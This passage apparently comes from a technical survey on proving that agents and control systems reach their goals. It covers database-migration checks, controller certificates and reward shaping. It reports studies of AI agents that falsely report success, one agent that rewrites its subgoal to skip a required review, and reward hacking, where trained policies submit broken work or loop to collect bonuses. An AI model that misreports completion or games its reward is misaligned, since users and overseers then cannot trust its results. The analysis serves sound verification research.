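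- the new database contains every order in the old one
- all traffic goes to the new database

If both hold at the same time, the goal holds, so the plan covers it. The gate for copying the orders compares the number of rows in the two databases. We assume that the copying tool never alters or invents a row, so equal counts at that point mean equal contents.

| Time | Event | Rows in old database | Rows in new database | Gate |
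|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent finishes copying | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Row counts match: pass |
| 02:00 to 02:20 | Customers place 200 more orders | 1,000,200 | 1,000,000 | No gate runs |
| 02:20 | The agent switches the traffic | 1,000,200 | 1,000,000 | All traffic goes to the new database: pass |

Both gates ran, both verdicts were correct at the time, and the plan covers the goal, but the run still ends in DONE with 200 orders missing.

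The theorem would hold if gate soundness meant that passing a gate guarantees its milestone is true at the end of the run. But then the row-count gate would be unsound, as would most gates that check something that can change later. Rewording the milestone as "the row counts matched at 02:00" would make it permanently true, but the milestones would no longer imply the goal.

One fix is to keep the condition true until the task ends. If the agent makes the old database read-only before the copy and keeps it that way until after the switch, nobody can add orders to it, so the two databases that matched at 02:00 still match at 02:20. But the shop can't take orders in the meantime. With replication, which copies each new order across as it arrives, the agent needs to stop orders only briefly, while it copies the last ones and switches. In both cases the designer has to show that nothing can make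 the condition false between the check and the end of the task. The argument is like the one for a loop invariant, except that it has to cover every person and program with access to the data, not only the agent.

The other fix is to check the condition again at the end, as the terminal benchmark described earlier does with the results of all its stages. In the migration, if the agent counted again right after the switch, it would find 1,000,200 rows against 1,000,000 and could copy the 200 missing orders.

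But the new database is now taking orders. After 200 new orders, both databases have 1,000,200 rows, and the count passes although the 200 older orders are still missing. Comparing order numbers may not reveal this either. If the new database numbers its orders in sequence, its first new order gets the number 1,000,001, the same as the first missing order. The gate that was sound at 02:00 is no longer sound after the switch, so the final check has to compare the contents of the rows.

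The final checks also have to test the state at the same moment. If they take an hour, something can change after one has passed. To save work, a designer can repeat only the checks for milestones that the coverage argument uses, since others, like "nothing is on top of B", may have been needed only for an earlier step.

Planning programs face the same problem. If the robot arm puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can lift B. Once B is on C, both parts of the goal have been true at some point, but A is on the table. Hoffmann and colleagues order the landmarks so that B goes onto C first and the arm doesn't have to undo its work. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a planner that treats an achieved landmark as "required again" if it has become false and is part of the goal.

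### Goal-Autopilot in 3,150 runs

Deng compared Autopilot with two other ways of running an agent. In Reflexion, a model reflects on its failed attempts and tries again. StateFlow also moves through a series of states, but a run can end in success without passing any gates. Each system attempted 70 tasks five times with each of three models, for a total of 1,050 runs. Twenty tasks were small coding problems with traps for careless programmers, and 50 were real issues in open-source projects, from SWE-bench Lite. Each run had a ten-minute limit, and hidden tests determined whether the work was correct.

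| Result | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success, work correct | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Reported success, work wrong | 10 (0.95%) | 85 (8.10%) | 263 (25.05%) |
| Work correct, success not reported | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stopped without success | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| Share of success reports that were wrong | 11% | 48% | 47% |

Deng's own table lists 85 correct completions for Autopilot, but the percentages in the text and the total of 1,050 runs both imply 80.

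Autopilot made far fewer false reports of success than StateFlow, but it also completed far fewer tasks. In 750 runs on SWE-bench Lite issues, it resolved none and falsely reported success five times. StateFlow made 253 false reports on the same issues. On the small coding problems, the false-success rates were 1.67% for Autopilot, 2.67% for Reflexion and 3.33% for StateFlow, and the gap between Autopilot and StateFlow could be due to chance.

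Autopilot audits the plan before the agent does any work, and this audit caused 866 of the 928 stalls. Of the 184 runs that got past the audit, ten (5.4%) were false successes. The audit is also a difference between Autopilot and StateFlow, so comparing the two systems does not isolate the effect of making gates run before a success report, although Deng presents the comparison that way. The breakdown of the stalls also includes three runs that had the stored status "done" but failed the hidden tests. Counting them as false successes would raise Autopilot's overall false-success rate from 0.95% to 1.24%.

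Deng added the audit because plan coverage had failed in an earlier set of 84 runs. Three of those runs ended in real false successes, all with the weakest model. The agent had passed every gate in the plan, but the plan didn't match the goal:

- One task asked for a file called hello.py and a set of unit tests. The plan asked for hellopy.py and had no gate for the tests.
- Another asked for a function that removes duplicate web addresses, with rules for capital letters, trailing slashes and other variations. The plan merged these requirements into plain deduplication, and one line of code that removes exact repeats was enough to pass.
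- A third asked for a function that evaluates arithmetic expressions and rejects attacks. The plan asked for a function that adds two whole numbers.

The audit has two stages. First, a short script checks that every Python file name in the goal also appears in the plan, and that the plan mentions tests and the rejection of bad input if the goal does. If the plan passes, a language model compares it with the goal to find missing requirements. Both stages compare wording, which is weaker than the logical implication the theorem needs. The script searches the plan's descriptions as well as its gates, so it accepts a file named in a description even if no gate examines that file.

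The audit also rejects usable plans. In a trial of 35 runs, it blocked 14, and Deng considers seven of these blocks unnecessary.

All ten false successes in the main experiment came from the strongest of the three models. According to Deng, the two weaker models couldn't write code plausible enough to pass. Deng attributes the false successes to gaps in what the plan covered, although a gate that wrongly passed bad code would have had the same effect.

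The experiment also failed the execution condition at first. Both comparison systems appeared to report false success in every run because an invalid setting prevented the language model from starting. The scripts then exited normally, and the test software recorded success. The problem might have gone unnoticed if the error rate had been less extreme. Deng repeated all 2,100 runs.

### Subgoals that an agent invents while it works

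Autopilot's plan is fixed before the work starts, but many agents revise their plans as they work, and a revision can weaken the goal. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that investigates a failed software release and must not send live traffic to unreviewed code. The agent replaces its completion condition with "production responds", which leaves out the review. It has permission for each individual action, so a filter that checks one action at a time would allow them all.

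In Zhu and Wang's system, a separate checker must approve every change to the agent's goals. The user first approves a formal contract that defines the required final condition, the forbidden states and the permitted sequences of actions. When the agent proposes subgoals for a parent goal, the checker examines every sequence of actions that could complete them and every state that could result. It approves the subgoals only if the parent goal's condition holds in all of those states. It also requires certain conditions to stay true throughout, and its approvals lapse when relevant data change.

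They prove that if the agent closes the top-level goal under these rules, the final state satisfies the contract's condition. The proof starts with the lowest subgoals, whose conditions the system checks directly. When all of a goal's subgoals have closed, the earlier approval implies that the goal's own condition holds in the current state. The same step is repeated for each higher goal, up to the top-level one.

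Much of the guarantee depends on the rule about subgoals, because it combines coverage with persistence. The rule concerns the state when the parent goal closes, not the earlier states when each subgoal closed. To apply it, the checker needs an accurate model of everything that can happen between a subgoal closing and the parent goal closing.

If the model of the migration includes customers placing orders after the copy, the checker will reject the plan because one possible sequence of events ends with missing rows. If the model leaves those orders out, the system has to detect them as outside changes and withdraw its approval before the agent switches the traffic. If it doesn't, a premise of the theorem is false, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the result.

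The theorem also relies on a final check, since the rules let the top-level goal close only if the contract's condition holds at that moment. This rule is enough to prove the conclusion without the reasoning about subgoals. The approvals are still useful because they can stop a bad plan before the agent acts on it. Neither the approvals nor the final check ensures that the agent ever finishes, or that the contract describes what the user wants.

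Zhu and Wang tested the system on 48 pairs of scripted cases. Each pair had one legitimate change of plan and one harmful one. The system prevented every forbidden state and completed all 48 legitimate tasks. The cases use small, fully specified models of the world. They test whether the software enforces its rules but don't measure how often real agents propose bad subgoals.

When several agents share a task, one of them may still be changing things when another reports success. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts a task only if validated work covers every required part and no action still under way could change the status of any part. In the migration, an unfinished job that could still write orders to the old database would block acceptance. The paper proves that accepted results are correct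 if the validators are adequate. Adequacy requires, among other things, that validated work covering every part always amounts to a correct result. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so a designer has to justify it separately for each kind of task.

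## Certifying that a controlled system arrives

In the database migration, a milestone became false because customers kept placing orders. Physical systems constantly have this problem, as when a heated room loses warmth or wind pushes a drone off course. Engineers can use control theory, the mathematics of steering such systems, to prove that a system reaches a target and stays there despite disturbances. These proofs use a *certificate*, a function of the system's state whose easily checked properties imply the result.

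### A number that keeps falling

Suppose an agent writes a controller for a room's heating. Let x be the difference, in degrees, between the room's temperature and the one the user wants. Every minute the controller removes a fifth of the difference, while weather and open doors change the temperature by an unknown amount w. One minute later the difference is

x′ = 0.8x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

The room starts 2 degrees too warm. The user accepts anything within 0.6 degrees of the requested temperature, so the target is |x| ≤ 0.6.

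Nobody can simulate every possible sequence of disturbances, but one calculation covers them all. The certificate is |x| itself, the distance from the requested temperature. After one minute,

|x′| ≤ 0.8|x| + 0.1 = |x| − (0.2|x| − 0.1)

Outside the target, |x| is more than 0.6, so the bracket is more than 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.02. The distance therefore falls by at least 0.02 every minute until the room reaches the target. It has to fall by 1.4, which takes at most 70 minutes.

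Engineers call functions of this kind *Lyapunov functions*, after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The classical version is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. The argument resembles the one for a program loop, but the loop's decreasing measure is a whole number, so it falls by at least 1 each time, while |x| can fall by smaller and smaller amounts. If w could be as large as 0.12, the distance would still fall every minute outside the target. But if w were 0.12 every minute, x would be 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8ⁿ after n minutes, which is always more than 0.6. A proof of arrival therefore has to show that the function falls by at least some fixed amount at each step outside the target.

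The 70-minute bound is pessimistic because it assumes the slowest fall throughout. Applying the inequality again and again gives a sharper bound for the distance after n minutes:

|x| ≤ 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.8ⁿ

The right side is 0.603 after 12 minutes and 0.582 after 13, so the room reaches the target within 13 minutes.

It also stays there. If |x| is at most 0.6, then a minute later it is at most 0.48 + 0.1 = 0.58. The milestone "the room is within 0.6 degrees" therefore continues to hold as long as the controller keeps running and the disturbance stays within its bound.

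The guarantee fails if the disturbance can be as large as 0.15. At x = 0.75, the controller removes 0.15 degrees each minute and the disturbance can add 0.15 back, so x can stay at 0.75 forever. If x starts at 2 degrees and the disturbance is a constant 0.15, x falls towards 0.75 but never below it. For this controller and target, the proof of arrival works only if the disturbance bound is below 0.12.

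### Ruling out unsafe states

A system can reach its target and still do damage on the way. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) showed how to rule this out without calculating which states the system can reach. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that is positive at every unsafe state and zero or negative at every starting state. If B can't become positive as the system moves, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

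Suppose the room is unsafe when it is more than 3 degrees from the requested temperature, and take B = |x| − 2. B is 0 at the start and more than 1 at every unsafe state. If |x| is at most 2, it is at most 1.7 a minute later, so B is negative from then on. This proof works for any disturbance up to 0.4, so the room remains safe under the disturbance of 0.15, for which the proof of arrival fails. But a room that stayed 2 degrees too warm forever would also satisfy the barrier conditions, so the user needs both certificates.

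For systems that move continuously, Prajna and Jadbabaie give two versions of the condition on B's movement. The stricter one requires that B never increases, which is enough to guarantee safety. The other requires only that B isn't increasing at states where B = 0, and a system can meet this condition and still become unsafe. Suppose x starts at −1 and moves right at speed 1, and every x from 1 upwards is unsafe. The function B = x³ is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe region. Its rate of change is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only place where B = 0. All the conditions hold, but x reaches the unsafe region after two seconds. Requiring B to be strictly decreasing wherever B = 0 restores the guarantee.

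### Detecting arrival from noisy readings

The proofs so far are about the true temperature, but an agent that has to report when the room is ready has only a thermometer. Suppose the thermometer is off by at most 0.03 degrees. If the agent reports success when the reading is within 0.6 degrees of the requested temperature, the room may be 0.63 degrees away, which would make the report a false pass.

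A sound check requires the reading to be within 0.57 degrees of the target, because the true difference is then at most 0.6. This check isn't complete, since a room that is 0.59 degrees too warm may give a reading of 0.62 and fail the check. The agent's wait is still finite, because every possible reading passes once the true difference is at most 0.54. The sharper bound guarantees this by minute 17, when it equals 0.534.

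Larger sensor errors can make it impossible to confirm arrival this way. With an error of up to 0.05, a sound threshold is 0.55. The true difference can stay just above 0.5 indefinitely while the reading stays just above 0.55, so the check never passes even though the room stays in its target.

The agent could also ignore the thermometer and report success after 13 minutes, relying on the proof. This is correct only if the model of the room is right, while relying on the reading requires only that the thermometer's error stay within its bound. Suppose the real disturbance is 0.15 every minute. An agent that relies on the proof reports success after 13 minutes, although the room is still 0.82 degrees too warm. An agent that relies on the reading never reports success, because the reading never drops below 0.72. When no reading has passed the check by minute 17, the user also learns that one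 of the assumptions is false. A designer can therefore use the measurement to decide whether the task is done, and the model to set a deadline.

These figures assume that the controller reacts to the true temperature. If it reacts to the reading, each correction may be wrong by a fifth of 0.03, or 0.006 degrees, which has the same effect as raising the disturbance bound to 0.106. The room still arrives, but the deadline for a passing reading moves from 17 minutes to 23.

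Real controllers often estimate their state from camera images, and the error in these estimates is harder to bound. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes the worst possible combination of perception errors and disturbances up to a fixed time. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes other methods that add a safety margin to the estimate, as the threshold of 0.57 does. Its own method instead includes the estimate's uncertainty in the state, so the certificate can depend on that uncertainty.

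### Agents that don't know whether they have arrived

An agent that relies on a language model's judgement has no such threshold. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognise that they have finished a physical task. They put 20 models in simulated houses and gave them 1,000 tasks, such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The models saw only camera images and were not told whether their actions had worked. They had to end each task with a report, which a program compared with the true state of the house.

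The researchers scored whether the house was in the required state at the end and, separately, whether the agent had also reported this correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the required state in 40.4% of tasks and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but Doubao also reported correctly in 37.1% of tasks and InternVL in only 17.4%.

Of the 399 tasks that InternVL ended in the required state, 201 ended without a report because the agent ran out of steps. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house. Claude Sonnet 4 made the opposite mistake, falsely reporting success in 69.9% of all tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0%. In the ten models analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress.

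Some tasks required no physical action, only a report on the state of a visible object, such as whether it was on or off. GPT-5.4 met the condition on the state of the house in 92.8% of these tasks, but it both met that condition and reported correctly in only 72.0%.

The failures could result from agents getting stuck, so Chen and colleagues repeated the tasks and told the agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reached the required state in 13.9 percentage points more tasks, and its share of correctly reported successes rose by almost as much. Claude Sonnet 4 gave far fewer false reports, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its share of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points.

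The study doesn't show whether a model that falsely reports success has misjudged the scene or is reporting success just to end the task. All the tasks took place in one simulator, so the rates may not carry over to real robots. The agent can still make the same two kinds of error as the thermometer, producing false passes if it reports too readily and leaving finished work unrecognised if it never reports.

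### When the disturbance is random

The heating controller can't guarantee arrival if the disturbance may be 0.15 every minute. But suppose w is +0.15 or −0.15 with equal probability, independently each minute. Outside the target, 0.8x is large enough that adding w never changes its sign, so the average of |x′| is exactly 0.8|x|. The distance therefore falls by at least 0.12 per minute on average, so the room reaches the target with probability 1, in at most 17 minutes on average.

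The room may not stay there, since it can move from 0.6 to 0.63 in the next minute. The result also requires the disturbances to be independent from one minute to the next. An open door that pushes the temperature the same way every minute can hold the room at 0.75, as before.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, combined this reasoning with a barrier. Their certificate, a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, proves that with probability at least p the system reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state. For p below 1, it is a continuous function V with four properties:

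1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V falls by at least a fixed amount at the next step.

For p = 0.9, V has to be at least 10 at every unsafe state. While the system is outside the target, V behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with at most 1, never goes into debt and plays only games that lose money on average. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 1 in 10, since otherwise a gambler who stopped at 10 would have more than 1 on average. The fixed expected fall also prevents the system from staying outside the target with V below 10 forever. So with probability at least 90%, the system reaches the target before V reaches 10, and therefore before entering an unsafe state.

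The certified probability is a lower bound, so a controller may succeed more often than its certificate guarantees. Žikelić and colleagues certified 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum upright and 90.4% for steering past obstacles. These were the highest thresholds for which their method found a certificate. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Xia and Cosner, 2026) extends certificates of this kind to systems that a controller can influence only through the random jumps that follow a contact.

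### Certificates that neural networks learn

The distance from the target was an obvious certificate for the room, but finding one for a robot with many moving parts is much harder. Prajna and Jadbabaie had a computer search among polynomials, which works best when polynomials also describe the system's motion. Researchers now often train a neural network as the certificate. As with proofs, nobody has to trust the method that found the certificate, as long as a sound verifier checks it.

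Žikelić and colleagues use two programs in a loop. A learner trains one network as the controller and another as the certificate. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole range of states and returns any states where a condition may fail, and the learner trains further on those. The loop ends when every check passes or time runs out.

The verifier checks a finite grid of points, but its result must hold for infinitely many states. It covers the states between grid points by using a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how quickly a function can change. In the heating example with |w| ≤ 0.1, moving x by a distance d changes |x| by at most d and the worst possible next value by at most 0.8d. The guaranteed fall can therefore change by at most 1.8d.

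Seventy test points at 0.61, 0.63 and so on up to 1.99 are then enough. The smallest guaranteed fall at any of them is 0.022. Every state between 0.6 and 2 is within 0.01 of a test point, so its fall is at least 0.022 − 0.018 = 0.004. With six variables, a grid with 70 points in each direction would have more than 100 billion points.

A tighter constant avoids most of this work. The two changes in the example partly cancel, so the fall changes by only 0.2 times the distance. With this constant, a single test at x = 1.3 covers the whole range. The fall there is 0.16, and it can drop by at most 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so it is at least 0.02 throughout the range.

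Certifying a high probability requires a very fine grid, because V has to rise steeply. For 99.9999%, it has to rise from 1 at the start to a million at the unsafe states. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, had the network learn the logarithm of V instead, which rises only from 0 to about 14. Together with tighter Lipschitz constants, this let them certify probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

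Verification has also become faster for systems without randomness. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extends a neural network verifier to check Lyapunov conditions for continuous motion, in some cases 10,000 times faster than dReal, an older general-purpose solver. Its training method also made the set of starting states from which the system provably settles between 5 and 150,000 times larger in volume than the comparison methods did. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reduces the verifier's work by using a network whose output is always positive away from the resting point, however it is trained.

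Language models can propose certificates too. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a formula for each of 105 control problems. The system first tested each formula at sampled states to find obvious mistakes, then used an automatic solver or Lean to prove every condition exactly. If a formula failed, the model received the counterexample or the unfinished proof and tried again. The system certified 81 problems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions imply safety or stability, which guards against gaps like the one in the 2004 barrier theorem.

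Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from earlier tools, some of which tolerate small numerical errors or skip a region around the resting point. Five tools had certified, by their own criteria, 19 of the 51 problems that at least one of them could handle. When Cao and colleagues required the exact conditions, 11 of these certificates passed, four failed, and the solver could neither prove nor refute the conditions for the other four.

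Even an exact proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs, because verifiers usually reason about exact numbers and computers round them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that passed verification but behaved differently once deployed.

### When the model is wrong

The proof for the room depends on two assumptions, that the controller removes a fifth of the difference and that the disturbance is at most 0.1. If either is wrong, the proof remains valid for the model but guarantees nothing about the room. The same problem affects a standard test of verification tools, a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) on the stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone. To make verification easier, the benchmark replaces the equations for the drone's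 motion with a small neural network trained to imitate that motion, so a successful proof applies to the imitation.

A certificate can still hold when its assumptions don't quite match the real system, if it leaves some margin for error. The heating controller still reaches its target when the disturbance is 0.11, and fails only from 0.12. *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (2026) proves a similar result for models that a robot learns from data. If the model is stable and its error near the target is below a certain threshold, the real robot also settles at the target, provided it starts close enough. The paper also shows that a model can predict the next physical state perfectly and still give a misleading certificate, because the certificate may depend on internal features that the model gets wrong.

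Data alone can't establish that the error is small enough. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot with a fixed plan, an approximate model and a finite set of single-step measurements. If the plan passes through an unmeasured situation, two possible robots can fit every measurement and then move in completely different ways. A certifier that is sound for both robots has to allow for both paths, and without further assumptions these can be arbitrarily far apart.

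The certifier therefore has to either assume a limit on how quickly the model's error can change between measured points or decline to certify. Measurements can refute such a limit but can't confirm that it holds everywhere. Similarly, a month of records with no disturbance above 0.1 doesn't prove that a disturbance in the room will never reach 0.15. Huang and colleagues' method requires the user to supply the limit from other knowledge, such as the physics of the robot, and declines to certify if the measurements contradict it.

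A user can also keep testing the certificate while the system runs. Without randomness this can be simple. If the true temperature difference goes from 1.0 to 0.93 in one minute, the disturbance must have been 0.13, so the model is wrong. When the certificate guarantees only that its value falls on average, a single rise doesn't show that the certificate is wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a monitor that bets against the certificate. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money, gains when the certificate's value falls less than guaranteed, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20 units. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

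In one example, a robot starts 10 units from its target and moves 0.01 at each step, forwards with probability 3/4 and backwards with probability 1/4. Its distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that it eventually arrives. The real route has a slope that makes the robot slip more often. On a gentle slope, the average fall is smaller than the certificate requires but still positive, so the robot arrives even though the certificate is invalid. On the steepest slope in the example, the robot always slips back at distance 5 and never arrives. An alarm is therefore evidence that the proof no longer applies, but the task may still succeed.

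The monitor can also miss real violations. In one test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller by 5%, which violated the certificate's condition at every step. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs, depending on the betting strategy. When they weakened the controller by 20%, it raised an alarm in all 50.

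## Rewarding an agent for progress

Developers also use checks to train agents. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent attempts many tasks, receives numbers called *rewards*, and gradually changes its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to get higher rewards. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, training pushes the pass rate up. Soundness doesn't guarantee that a higher pass rate means the agent achieves the goal more often, because soundness concerns only whether a given pass implies the goal.

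### More passes and fewer correct programs

Suppose a check accepts a program only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a faithful specification, so every program that passes is correct. Policy A writes mostly correct programs but seldom finishes the proof. Policy B works mostly on the proof and submits a broken program whenever it can't finish it.

| Share of all runs | Policy A | Policy B |
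|---|---|---|
| Correct program, finished proof (pass) | 20% | 30% |
| Correct program, no finished proof (false fail) | 70% | 0% |
| Wrong program | 10% | 70% |
| Goal rate | 90% | 30% |

Policy A has a goal rate of 90% and policy B has a goal rate of 30%. Neither ever produces a false pass. Moving from A to B lowers the goal rate by 60 points but also lowers the false-fail rate by 70, so the pass rate rises by 10 points and training for passes favours B.

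If a check is sound, the pass rate is only a lower bound on the goal rate. A rise in the pass rate therefore guarantees a rise in the goal rate only if the new pass rate is above the old goal rate, which here is 90%. If the check is also complete, the two rates are equal, so any rise in the pass rate is also a rise in the goal rate.

Policy B is better for a user who throws away every program that fails the check, because it delivers 30 usable programs in 100 runs instead of 20. The harm comes when the developer runs the check only during training and users later rely on everything the agent writes.

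### Bonuses for getting closer

If an agent is rewarded only for passing and never passes a long task, it always receives 0 and has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

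A coding agent could do the same. Suppose it earns 1 whenever a failing test starts to pass, and 5 for finishing the task. Training often *discounts* later rewards, here by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by 0.9ᵗ. The agent can fix the test now and finish the task four steps later, or it can break and fix the test forever, earning 1 every second step:

finishing: 1 + 5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 4.28

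looping: 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The loop is worth more, so the best policy under this reward never finishes. Raising the final reward above about 6.5 would solve this case, but if finishing took ten steps instead of four, the final reward would have to be above 12.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The bonus goes wrong because the agent gains by fixing the test and loses nothing by breaking it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to remove this imbalance. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. With a discount factor γ, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

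F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left, whatever route the agent took. If every policy starts in the same state and the potential is 0 wherever an attempt ends, the bonuses change every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For a run that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches 0 if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

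In the coding example, let Φ be 1 while the test passes and 0 otherwise, and set it to 0 when the task ends. Fixing the test now earns 0.9, and breaking it loses 1. The loss comes one step later, so its discounted value is also 0.9, and each round of the loop is worth 0. The agent that finishes gets 0.9 for fixing the test, loses 0.1 on each of the next three steps, and loses 1 when Φ drops to 0 at the end. These amounts also cancel after discounting, which leaves the final reward, worth 5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.28, so finishing is now better than looping.

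Any bounded function of the state can serve as a potential, whereas a Lyapunov function proves arrival only if it falls as the system moves. An inaccurate potential may slow learning, but it leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any other form of bonus, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

The potential can be based on milestones. Klassen describes one of their test environments, a grid where the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of -1, and the potential is minus a rough estimate of the steps left, so it jumps up with every flag. The agent can't gain reward from the same flag twice, because the state records which flags it has collected.

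### What has to be true when an attempt ends

The requirement that the potential is 0 at the end is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what can go wrong without it, using an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. If it starts from a state with potential 0 and the discount factor is γ, it receives 1000γ for the wrong state and 100 + 10γ for the right one. It therefore receives more for the wrong state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and discount factors used in practice are nearly always higher.

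The final state's potential has to be 0, so that the last step takes away whatever bonus the agent has gained on the way. Leaving out the bonus on the last step isn't enough, because the states just before the end may have different potentials, which would then remain in the sum. The potential must also be 0 when a time limit ends the attempt. The state where the agent is stopped counts as final for that attempt, even if the agent passes through the same state in the middle of another one.

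### When a substitute reward is safe

Potential-based bonuses don't change how the original reward ranks policies, so they can't correct a reward that differs from the goal. If the original reward is for passing the proof check, B still ranks above A even with the bonuses.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can safely train on a substitute reward, or *proxy*. They call a proxy and the true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The switch from A to B shows that passes and correct programs are a hackable pair.

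In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values all three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. To earn more reward, the robot has to clean at least one more of those two rooms, and the most it can leave out in exchange is the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

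This changes if the robot may choose at random. Suppose it cleans each room with probability 50%, then switches to 60% for the attic, 50% for the bedroom and 10% for the kitchen. The expected proxy reward rises from 1.0 to 1.1, but the expected number of clean rooms falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a similar switch exists for almost every proxy. Their result covers all policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions, including policies that choose at random. The proxy and the true reward are unhackable only if they rank all these policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

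The reason is that expected reward is linear in *visit counts*. The visit count for a state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. In the cleaning example, the counts are the three probabilities, so a policy is a point in three-dimensional space and each reward increases steadily in one direction. If two rewards increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, as the switch above does. A policy can be changed this way if there is room to move in every direction around its point, as there is when the policy gives every action some chance.

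Suppose an agent submits one output to a pass-or-fail check, chosen at random from a finite list, and can use any probabilities. Suppose also that some outputs pass and others don't, and that some meet the goal and others don't. Then, by this result, passing and meeting the goal are an unhackable pair only if the outputs that pass are exactly those that meet the goal, so the check has to be sound and complete.

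The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, meaning all those whose reward is within some fixed distance of the best, or only the nearly deterministic ones. It doesn't apply to finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. For any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when two policies that used to differ in reward are tied, before their order reverses.

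A designer's own proxy may still be hackable on a finite set, as the attic example shows. Small differences in value can also matter. If the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable for a robot that makes fixed choices. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth only 2.5.

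Training can still go well when a pair is hackable, because the definition counts every pair of policies, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. It also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change instead. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest that later work consider how likely training is to reach each policy.

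### Turning a logical goal into a reward

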